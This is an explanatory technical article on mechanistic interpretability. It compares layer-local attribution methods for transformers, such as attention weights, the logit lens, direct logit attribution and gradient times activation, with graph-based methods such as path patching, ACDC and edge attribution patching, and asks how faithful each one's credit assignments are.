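# Tracing credit across a transformer's layers or scoring one layer at a time: how faithful are the attributions?

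## How a transformer passes information, and what it means to attribute an output

In language model research, attribution means dividing the credit for an output, usually a single predicted word, among the things that produced it. The credit may go to words in the prompt or to parts of the model, from a whole layer down to one unit or connection. Some methods score each part by itself, at one layer, while others trace influence from part to part through the whole model. The scores are useful only if they accurately reflect the model, a property called faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a developer who uses an explanation of a wrong prediction to find the misleading cue behind it. An unfaithful explanation would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

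### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most language models in wide use, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then go through a stack of layers. At the end, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

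A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Each layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the layers into a plain sum. With h₀ for the embedding and L layers, the final vector is

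h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Multiplying by the unembedding preserves sums, so the logit of any token is also a sum, with one term for each block. However, transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it, and the scale depends on everything in the stream at that point. Researchers usually treat the scale as a constant for a fixed input, but removing a component changes it.

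An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. Heads move information between positions, and Elhage and colleagues split this operation into two parts. The QK circuit computes the attention pattern, the weights that set how much each position takes from itself and from every earlier position. It does this by matching a "query" vector from the receiving position against "key" vectors from the source positions. The OV circuit determines what the head moves. It reads a "value" vector at each source position, averages these vectors using the pattern's weights, and writes the result through an output matrix as the attention output.

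The split matters for attribution because the OV part is linear once the attention pattern is fixed, but the pattern itself depends nonlinearly on the input. Many tracing methods therefore freeze the pattern. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Circuit Tracing* that, as a result, their graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it.

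The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron (ReLU, for instance, sets negative values to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. Because of the nonlinear step, the effect of one input on the MLP's output depends on the other inputs, so there is no single obvious way to divide the credit among them.

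A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer writes its negative, so a head in layer 2 can influence an MLP in layer 20 without going through the layers between them. Elhage and colleagues describe this implicit connection with a virtual weight, the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later component's input weights. An early component can affect the final output directly, when its contribution goes straight to the unembedding, or indirectly, when later components use that contribution to compute their own outputs.

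Multiplying out a whole model in this way gives one term for each route from input to output. The shortest route skips every layer and runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding, so its contribution to the prediction depends only on the current token, as in predicting "Obama" after "Barack". The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. A model with 12 attention layers of 12 heads each and no MLPs has 13¹² routes, about 23 trillion, because a route can pass through any one of the 12 heads at each layer or skip the layer.

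Even a one-layer transformer can be hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes one that completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The last step is to predict "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to the logits. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly high. The sum of the three contributions therefore explains the prediction exactly, but no one could find that explanation by looking only at which token each path favours.

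### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Splitting a logit into terms helps only if the terms are interpretable. Individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and whole heads and MLP blocks play many unrelated roles across different texts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a direction or unit that is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning.

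*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work with two features and a single number. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is on, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently, both are on for 0.25% of inputs. A readout with a ReLU then recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are.

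Superposition makes weights harder to interpret. In the one-layer model above, the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection is only harmful, and *Characterizing interference weights* attributes it to forcing too many connections through a narrow stream. A large weight is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the connection. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because rotating perfectly separate directions away from the neuron axes also produces them.

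To try to undo the mixing, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder on the activations at one place in the model, for example the residual stream after layer 10. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z of feature activations, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero. This leaves a short list of active features for each token, many with a recognisable theme. A recognisable theme doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, though. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

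A transcoder has nearly the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. This makes tracing much easier because, with attention patterns and normalisation frozen, earlier features affect the input to a later feature linearly, and a linear effect has an unambiguous size. A cross-layer transcoder is a variant whose features write to several later layers at once. Transcoders describe how the model computed an activation, whereas sparse autoencoders describe what the activation contains. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks the field, himself included, underrated how big a change this was. A transcoder can predict the right output by a method that the MLP does not use.

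### Scores, interventions and circuits

An attribution score estimates how much a part of the model contributed to some quantity, typically the logit of the predicted token or the difference between two candidate tokens' logits. To check these scores, researchers intervene on the model while it runs. In ablation, they replace an internal value with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measure what changes. In patching, they copy a value from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, a researcher might take one attention head's output from a run on "The capital of Italy is" and paste it into a run on "The capital of France is". If the model now predicts "Rome", that output carried information about the country.

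*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) combines scores with interventions in a typical way. It ranks the heads and MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by their scores, then removes or restores the top-ranked ones step by step and records how the model's confidence in its prediction changes.

A circuit is meant to explain more than a ranking does. It is a subgraph of the model proposed as the explanation of a behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

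Suppose head A adds 2 to the answer's logit directly, and a later MLP, B, reads A's output and adds 3 that it would not otherwise have added. A method that measures only direct effects gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 3. A method that traces B's contribution back to its source gives A a score of 5, which matches the drop in the logit when A is ablated. Both sets of scores are calculated correctly, but A's direct score of 2 does not predict how much the logit would fall without A.

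Layer-local attribution scores a component or feature at one layer, or by its direct effect alone, and does not follow its influence through later components. Graph-based attribution scores the connections between parts and traces credit back along them through many layers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains that one backward pass can give a relevance score to every hidden state in every layer, but those scores don't show how relevance flowed from one state to the next, so they are not enough to build a graph. Scoring the connections takes a separate calculation for each target, which the researchers made practical by packing many targets into one pass.

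The two families differ in degree. Units from a single layer can serve as the nodes of a graph. *ADAG* (2026) draws edges between ordinary MLP neurons, and *DifFRACT* (2026) trains a separate transcoder for each layer of an image generator and traces paths between their features. Ameisen and colleagues, who prefer cross-layer transcoders, say that per-layer ones or plain neurons would also work in their method. Some methods fall in between, such as one that follows influence through one later component and then stops.

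### Three questions called faithfulness

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) informally defines faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation represents the true reasoning process behind a model's behaviour. There is no agreed test for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) finds that most earlier work either leaves the idea informal or replaces it with one particular check. *Navigating Disagreement* reports that these checks conflict and that the literature offers little justification for choosing one over another. For attributions inside a model, "faithfulness" can refer to at least three separate questions.

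A circuit, the selected part of the model, is behaviourally faithful if it reproduces the full model's output. To test this, researchers keep the circuit, overwrite everything outside it with baseline values and compare the result with the full model's output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that several circuits may implement the same behaviour, and that preserving one measure of it can hide changes in others, so a good result is compatible with more than one explanation.

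We can test an attribution by checking whether it predicts the effects of interventions. If head A has a score of 5, ablating it should lower the output by 5. It may not, even when all the scores add up to the output, because graph methods often compute the scores on a simplified copy of the model. *DifFRACT* therefore removes one source feature at a time in the original image generator and correlates the actual changes with the predicted ones.

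An explanation is mechanistically faithful if its steps are the model's own steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this explanatory faithfulness and defines it by how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given range of inputs.

An explanation can reproduce a model's output and still misdescribe how the model computes it. Olah uses sorting algorithms as an example. Given the list 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort takes each number in turn and slides it left into place, so memory reads 2 4 3 1, then 2 3 4 1, then 1 2 3 4. Merge sort orders each half first, giving 2 4 and 1 3, and then merges them into 1 2 3 4. The two programs return the same output for every list, but a description of how one works is false of the other. The difference affects the output if the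 first two numbers in memory are swapped after the first stage of each program, because insertion sort then returns 1 4 2 3 and merge sort returns 1 3 4 2.

The same gap exists in language models. Ameisen and colleagues rewrite a model's computation on one prompt so that its outputs match the original exactly, but they warn that the rewritten version may still use different mechanisms. They therefore perturb both and compare the responses. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion formally in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They show that a bound on the error in overall input-output behaviour guarantees only behavioural faithfulness.

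Interventions help, but some can't distinguish between two mechanisms. Deleting the 1 from memory after the first stage makes both sorting programs return 2 3 4. An attribution can therefore correctly predict the effect of an ablation even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Comparing internal states is a stricter test, and Olah suspects that two sorting programs with the same memory after every step would have to be the same algorithm. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It checks each step of an explanation against the corresponding part of the model, both in isolation and as part of the chain from the input onwards, because small errors in individual steps can compound into a large one.

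## Methods that score one layer at a time

The attribution methods that need the least computation take their scores from values that a transformer already computes while processing a prompt. They need no substitute model and at most one extra backward pass through the network, and some measure their chosen quantity exactly. Researchers mostly disagree about whether that quantity explains why the model gave its answer.

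### Attention weights and value norms

If an attention head puts 0.7 of its weight on "Paris", that doesn't necessarily mean "Paris" accounts for 70% of what the head did. The weights look like shares of credit because they are positive and add up to 1.

However, what the head adds to the residual stream also depends on its OV circuit. If f(xⱼ) is the vector that this circuit produces from source position j, and αⱼ is the weight on that position, then

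head output = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + α₃f(x₃) + …

A small weight on a long vector can therefore contribute more than a large weight on a short one. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes scoring each position by the length of its weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖. This corrects a bias towards common tokens, which, according to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), often receive high weights but have short vectors.

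A vector's length does not depend on its direction, so a head can write a long vector that has no effect on the answer's logit. In deeper layers, the vector at "Paris" may also hold information about other words, because earlier heads have already moved information between positions. Attention rollout is meant to account for this mixing by combining the attention weights of successive layers, which makes it a tracing method.

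### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued in 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied types of network older than the transformer. Most were recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

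They first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures of importance. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as a word's input changes, and deletion measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets and classes, mean τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and deletion. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that handles each word separately, τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the low agreement, since its vector at one word may carry information from the whole text.

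Jain and Wallace then kept each trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification). They often found such weights. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network gave the same score of 0.01. The main exception was patients whom the network classed as diabetic. Changing the weights did change the prediction for these patients, perhaps because a few words in the summary are enough to determine the diagnosis.

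Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, independently of the layers that normally compute them. No trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought Jain and Wallace's standard was too strict, because attention could offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

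In their own experiments, they first set a baseline by forcing the attention layer to weight all words equally and retraining the network. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by less than 0.01. Attention contributed almost nothing there, so it is unsurprising that changing it made no difference. On the diabetes data, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete network that had to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. It succeeded, although its weights were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. On film reviews, one adversary had an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested its weights by giving them to a simple network that could look at only one word at a time. This network scored 0.905 with the original's weights, 0.863 with equal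 weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. The original weights evidently marked words that are informative about the label. On a dataset about anemia, though, the adversary's weights were as useful as the original's.

That result supports attention as a guide to informative words, which is a weaker claim than faithfulness, because a word can be informative about the label even if this particular network didn't rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversarial models are a problem for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested the weights more directly by changing them in trained text classifiers. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but in many cases ranking the weights by gradient predicted the effects better than ranking them by size.

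Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tested what attention can reveal about a language model's heads. They gave six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, long texts containing one relevant fact and asked questions that required understanding it. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write in the direction of "Yuki", the name that answers the question. Their method scores a head by how much it adds to the answer's logit from the relevant passage, minus what it adds from an equal length of other text. In their illustration, a head with an attention weight of 0.30 on the passage adds nothing to the answer's logit, while a head with a weight of 0.08 adds 1.3.

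To check the rankings, they disabled the top heads by replacing each one's query with an average. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads by logit score reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an older method, which selects heads that attend to the token being copied, reduced it to 0.292. The older method differs in several ways, so the fairer comparison is with their own score computed from attention weights alone. Disabling the heads that score ranked highest reduced the overlap to 0.148. In Qwen3-32B, the overlap was 0.077 after disabling the top heads by logit score and 0.346 after disabling those chosen by attention alone. The two rankings did about equally well on two other models. The attention ranking did better on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling its top 20 heads left an overlap of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for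 the logit score. Attention weights therefore work reasonably well for finding important heads in some models but poorly in others.

### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

Gema and colleagues' score depends on converting a vector inside the model into an effect on a token's logit. The best-known way to do this is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after any layer, as if no layers remained, and ranks the possible next tokens. Repeating this at every layer shows at which layer the answer becomes the top-ranked token.

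*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) uses the lens on code-reasoning problems to find where in the late layers a wrong answer overtakes the correct one. The researchers kept a model's component scores only if decoding its last layer reproduced the model's output on at least 90% of the examples, and twelve of sixteen models passed. The late switch appeared across the models, but it came mainly from attention in the Qwen2.5 base models and mainly from MLPs in the Llama and DeepSeek-Coder models that passed.

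The lens assumes that middle layers already represent tokens in the same directions as the last layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that they mostly do not. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the design of GPT-2 small and examined the connections between components in the middle of the stack. When he used the unembedding to interpret what the earlier component wrote, and the later layer's own directions to interpret what the later component read, the two interpretations had a correlation of −0.02. When he used the later layer's directions for both, the correlation was 0.28, which showed that the unembedding had hidden the connection. The tuned lens, a variant, tries to correct for this by training a linear map for each layer so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one. Its results therefore depend on the fitted map as well as the model.

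Direct logit attribution applies the final readout to the output of one component instead of the whole stream. Let cᵢ be what component i adds to the residual stream at the last position, σ the scale by which the final normalisation divides the stream on this prompt, γ the normalisation's learned gains, and u_y the unembedding vector of the answer token y. The score is

DLAᵢ(y) = u_y · (γ ⊙ cᵢ / σ)

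where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (Some models also subtract the mean from the stream before dividing, which can be done to each cᵢ separately.) Together with the embedding's own term and any constant terms, the scores add up to the answer's logit. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this form, with the scale held at its value from the forward pass.

The score can be split further because a head's output is a sum over source positions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these terms over each of two stretches of the prompt to compare their direct contributions to the next token. Neurons and sparse autoencoder features can be scored the same way, since each adds a fixed direction multiplied by its activation.

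Direct logit attribution identifies which components put the answer into the final vector. Its main attraction is that the arithmetic is exact for the direct path once the scale is fixed. It also requires only a single forward pass and no training. Gema and colleagues estimate that patching the heads one by one takes about a hundred times as much computation.

It does not show which components the answer depends on. Suppose component A writes 2 to u, a direction in the residual stream that the unembedding ignores, and −1 to the answer direction. Component B, one layer later, reads u with weight 1.5 and so writes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the answer direction. Nothing else contributes, so the answer's logit is −1 + 3 = 2.

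Direct logit attribution gives A a score of −1 and B a score of +3, which add up to the logit of 2. But B wrote its 3 only because A had written on u, so tracing that 3 back to A gives A a total of −1 + 3 = +2. Ablating A confirms this total, because u drops to zero, B writes nothing, and the logit falls from 2 to 0. A researcher who relied on the direct scores would have expected removing A to raise the logit to 3.

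### When later heads erase what earlier ones wrote

These methods can also make the opposite mistake and credit a component whose contribution never reaches the output. This can happen when a later component removes what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that models do this to free up space in the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model, and reported it in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*.

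They tracked how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream at later points. For a component's output b and the stream a, the measure is a·b / ‖b‖², which is 1 if b is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For one head in the first layer, L0H2, the value was about 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they cancelled about 91% of its output.

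This could have been a coincidence, since the six heads might have written that direction regardless of L0H2's output. To test this, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the values these heads read and left everything else unchanged. The heads then largely stopped erasing L0H2's output, 0.91 of which remained after the block instead of 0.12.

Direct logit attribution records the writing and the erasing as two separate contributions. The researchers computed scores for the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position of 30 text samples. L0H2's scores had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the erasing heads, which on average canceled 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. The total was still correct, but a reader looking only at L0H2's score would have overestimated its influence.

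To build adversarial examples that exploit this, the researchers looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors point the same way as L0H2's output and wrote prompts that lead naturally to them. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution credited L0H2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with input from 300 unrelated texts, its score stayed roughly the same, so L0H2 could not have been using the prompt to work out the answer. When they did the same to the four heads with the highest direct scores on these prompts, the scores changed drastically, as expected for heads that respond to the text.

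The experiment covered one head in one small model, using four prompts written to bring out the problem, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging scores over prompts with different answers, which would expose a constant contribution like L0H2's, and combining direct logit attribution with patching.

### Direct scores in recent work

Researchers still use direct logit attribution widely, and work from 2026 shows more clearly how much its scores can differ from the effects of interventions. Gema and colleagues list three sources of error. The final scale varies between steps, which changes the size of scores but not their order within a step. Later heads can amplify or cancel an earlier head's output, or even reverse the sign of its effect. Later MLPs can turn an output that looks irrelevant into one that supports the answer. A linear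 correction such as the tuned lens can help with the first two but not the third, because MLPs are nonlinear.

They compared their scores with patching on two models. For each head, they took its output from a run with the relevant fact in the text and inserted it into a run without that fact. The top ten heads under each method were mostly in the upper layers, but the two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma, the logit score also selected several first-layer heads that patching did not. The researchers could not tell whether these were errors like the L0H2 case or heads with backups elsewhere, whose individual effects patching would miss. Their group ablations show only that the selected heads matter together, not that each one matters.

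Oskin's results are more detailed because he scored all 46,080 neurons and attention-head channels in his model. On 115 fairly confident predictions, the contributions against the predicted token typically added up to 20 times the net contribution in its favour. The number of "important" components therefore depends on whether positive and negative contributions are allowed to cancel. It took a median of 53 components to reach 90% of the net contribution, but 23,971 to reach 90% of the total ignoring signs.

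The scores identified components that matter. Removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. The scores were much worse at predicting the size of the effect. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the logit fell by 42%, 50% and 47%, respectively, of the amount their scores implied. The remaining components made up for the rest of the expected drop, an effect called self-repair.

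The fixed scale also caused a problem. Removing components makes the final vector shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow. In the original GPT-2, this effect was so strong that the answer's logit rose when Oskin removed components that had contributed to it. He therefore prefers to measure damage by how far the answer's logit exceeds the runner-up's, which doesn't change when all logits shift by the same amount.

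He also asked which components could produce the answer without help from the others at the same position. A search that accounted for which components feed into which found such sets, with a median size of 8. The 8 components with the highest direct scores produced the answer in only 7% of cases. A component that writes the answer, like B in the example above, may be unable to do so without the components that supply its input.

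### Gradient times activation

To score all the features of a sparse autoencoder at once, researchers often multiply each feature's activation zᵢ by the gradient of some output y:

scoreᵢ = zᵢ × ∂y/∂zᵢ

The gradient is the rate at which y changes as the activation rises, so the product estimates how much y would fall if the feature were switched off. One backward pass computes all the gradients. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) mainly tests a related score called SHAP, but it also uses a version of this product that replaces zᵢ with its distance from a baseline value.

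The choice of y determines what the scores describe. Xie and Al-Moubayed score 32,768 features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small by their effect on a probe, a separate classifier trained to read a sentence's sentiment from the features. If the probe is linear, its gradient is constant and the scores describe the probe exactly. They may still be wrong about GPT-2, which could use the same features differently or not at all.

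If y is the model's own logit, the gradient passes through every later layer, so the scores include indirect effects. In the example with A and B, a small increase in u raises the logit by 1.5 times as much. A's score is therefore 2 × 1.5 − 1 = +2, which is the correct effect of ablating it. B's score is still +3. The two scores add up to 5 although the logit is only 2, because the 3 that B writes is counted in both, so scores from different layers cannot be added together. A's score also does not show that its influence went through B, which is why the method still belongs with the layer-local ones.

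The estimate is reliable only if the model behaves roughly linearly between the feature's current value and zero. Suppose B instead writes 3 whenever u is above 1 and nothing otherwise. At u = 2, a slight change in u doesn't change what B writes, so A's score goes back to −1, even though ablating A still lowers the logit by 2.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* measured how far the scores in a language model are from adding up to the logit. On a normalised measure of this gap, where 0 is a perfect match, it reports 1.01 for input times gradient, 6.59 for the gradient alone and 0.73 for its own tracing method. A smaller gap does not prove that the scores are faithful, since the direct scores in the A and B example add up perfectly.

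Gradient-based scores can also cancel each other. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) looks for the parts of a multilingual model that make it refuse a request. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each MLP block consists of many smaller networks. Direct logit attribution gave −3.0 to the expert block in layer 17, +2.5 to the one in layer 18 and −2.0 to layer 18's attention. Because these terms partly cancel, the researchers relied on gradient times activation, which gave +9.5 to layer 18's expert block, −8.9 to its attention and almost nothing to any other layer, including layer 17. The two methods agree on the signs in layer 18, but the gradient scores there are about four times as large. They also nearly cancel, summing to only +0.6.

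## Methods that trace credit through the model's own components

To show that head A affects an answer through MLP B, a method has to score the connection between A and B as well as the components themselves. Researchers can do this without training anything new, by treating the model's own heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph. The methods range from patching one connection at a time, which is exact but slow, to estimating every connection from a single backward pass.

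### The component graph

The nodes of the graph are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input embedding and the output logits. Each component reads the sum of all earlier components' outputs from the residual stream. An edge connects each earlier component to the one that reads its output, however many layers apart they are. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Most of these edges (31,320) lead into heads, because each head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values.

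Testing an edge takes two prompts, an original and a corrupted version. One of Hanna and colleagues' tasks is indirect object identification, which is common in the literature. In a typical original prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should complete it with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with another name, such as "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

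The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt but changes some terms in the sums that components read. If z_u is the output of component u in the current run and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, component v reads

input to v = Σ_u [ i_uv · z_u + (1 − i_uv) · z′_u ]

where i_uv is 1 for an edge left intact and 0 for a corrupted one. Patching a whole component changes what every later component reads from it. Patching an edge changes what only one of them reads.

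In the earlier example, A writes 2 to a direction that only B reads and −1 to the answer direction, and B turns the 2 into 3 for the answer. Suppose both components output zero on the corrupted prompt. Corrupting the edge from A to B lowers the answer logit by 3, so that edge scores +3. Corrupting the edge from A to the logits raises the answer logit by 1, so that edge scores −1. The two scores add up to A's total effect of 2 and separate its effect through B from its direct effect. The edge from B to the logits also scores +3, but this is the same contribution as the edge from A to B, measured later on the same path.

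### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching to work out how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. To measure the effect of a sending head on a receiving head, the researchers use four forward passes:

1. They run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. They run the corrupted prompt and store those too.
3. They run the clean prompt again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head held at its clean output. They record what the receiver would have computed.
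4. They run the clean prompt once more with the receiver set to that recorded value, and see how much the logit difference changes.

The first two passes serve every pair of heads, so each further connection costs two passes.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route that passes through them, but the researchers let the MLPs recompute in the third pass. The measured effect therefore includes routes from the sender through an MLP to the receiver, so a large effect doesn't prove that the sender affects the receiver directly.

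Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to complete routes from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to what it received. They write the network out in full and give every occurrence of the input x its own label:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

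Each label corresponds to one route, so changing x₃ alone tests the route through both layers. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, and x is 1. The output is then 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Setting x₃ to 0 lowers it to 3, so this route has an effect of 2. Setting x₂ to 0 instead lowers the output by 1. Setting both to 0 lowers it by 2 rather than 3, because f₁'s output can't go below zero, so even exact path effects need not add up to their combined effect.

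Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known explanation of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, if a text has mentioned "Nathan" and "N" appears again, the model predicts "athan". According to the explanation, a head in one layer labels each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, then attends to a position whose label matches the current token and copies the token at that position. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the researchers left the routes in this explanation intact and corrupted the other routes into the two induction heads. They found that the explanation had identified relevant heads but left out much of what passed between them. It accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding routes in which first-layer heads process a token before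 the induction heads read it raised this to 48.6%.

### Pruning the graph edge by edge

Path patching requires a researcher to decide which routes to test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automates the search. In the paper, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, but they can also be single neurons or separate token positions.

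The algorithm starts with the full graph G and works from the output back to the input. At each node it tries corrupting each incoming edge in turn, on top of all the edges it has already removed. It measures the damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If H is the current graph and H′ is the same graph without the edge, the algorithm removes the edge permanently when

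D_KL(G ‖ H′) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit. Since τ limits the damage from each removal rather than the total, many small losses can add up to a large one.

ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge for each prompt, or about 32,000 passes in GPT-2 small. On a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues also report that the results depend strongly on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which the algorithm tested the edges.

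The order in which ACDC tests components matters most when a model has backups. Suppose two heads supply the same information and either is enough. Corrupting just one changes nothing, so a ranking by individual effects would leave out both. ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit works, but it presents only one of the two interchangeable heads as the source. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that small differences in the prompts can change which head is kept, which is one reason repeated searches return different circuits.

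### Estimating every edge at once

Patching every edge quickly requires too much computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron counts once per token. Patching all of them would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of prompts.

Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these passes with a linear estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. If L is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, the score of an edge is

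EAP(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

The first factor is how much u's output changes between the two prompts. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input, which includes effects through everything after v. One forward pass on each prompt gives the first factor for every component, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the second, which is the same for all edges into a given input. These three passes are enough to score the whole graph, whatever its size. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores or builds the circuit with a greedy search.

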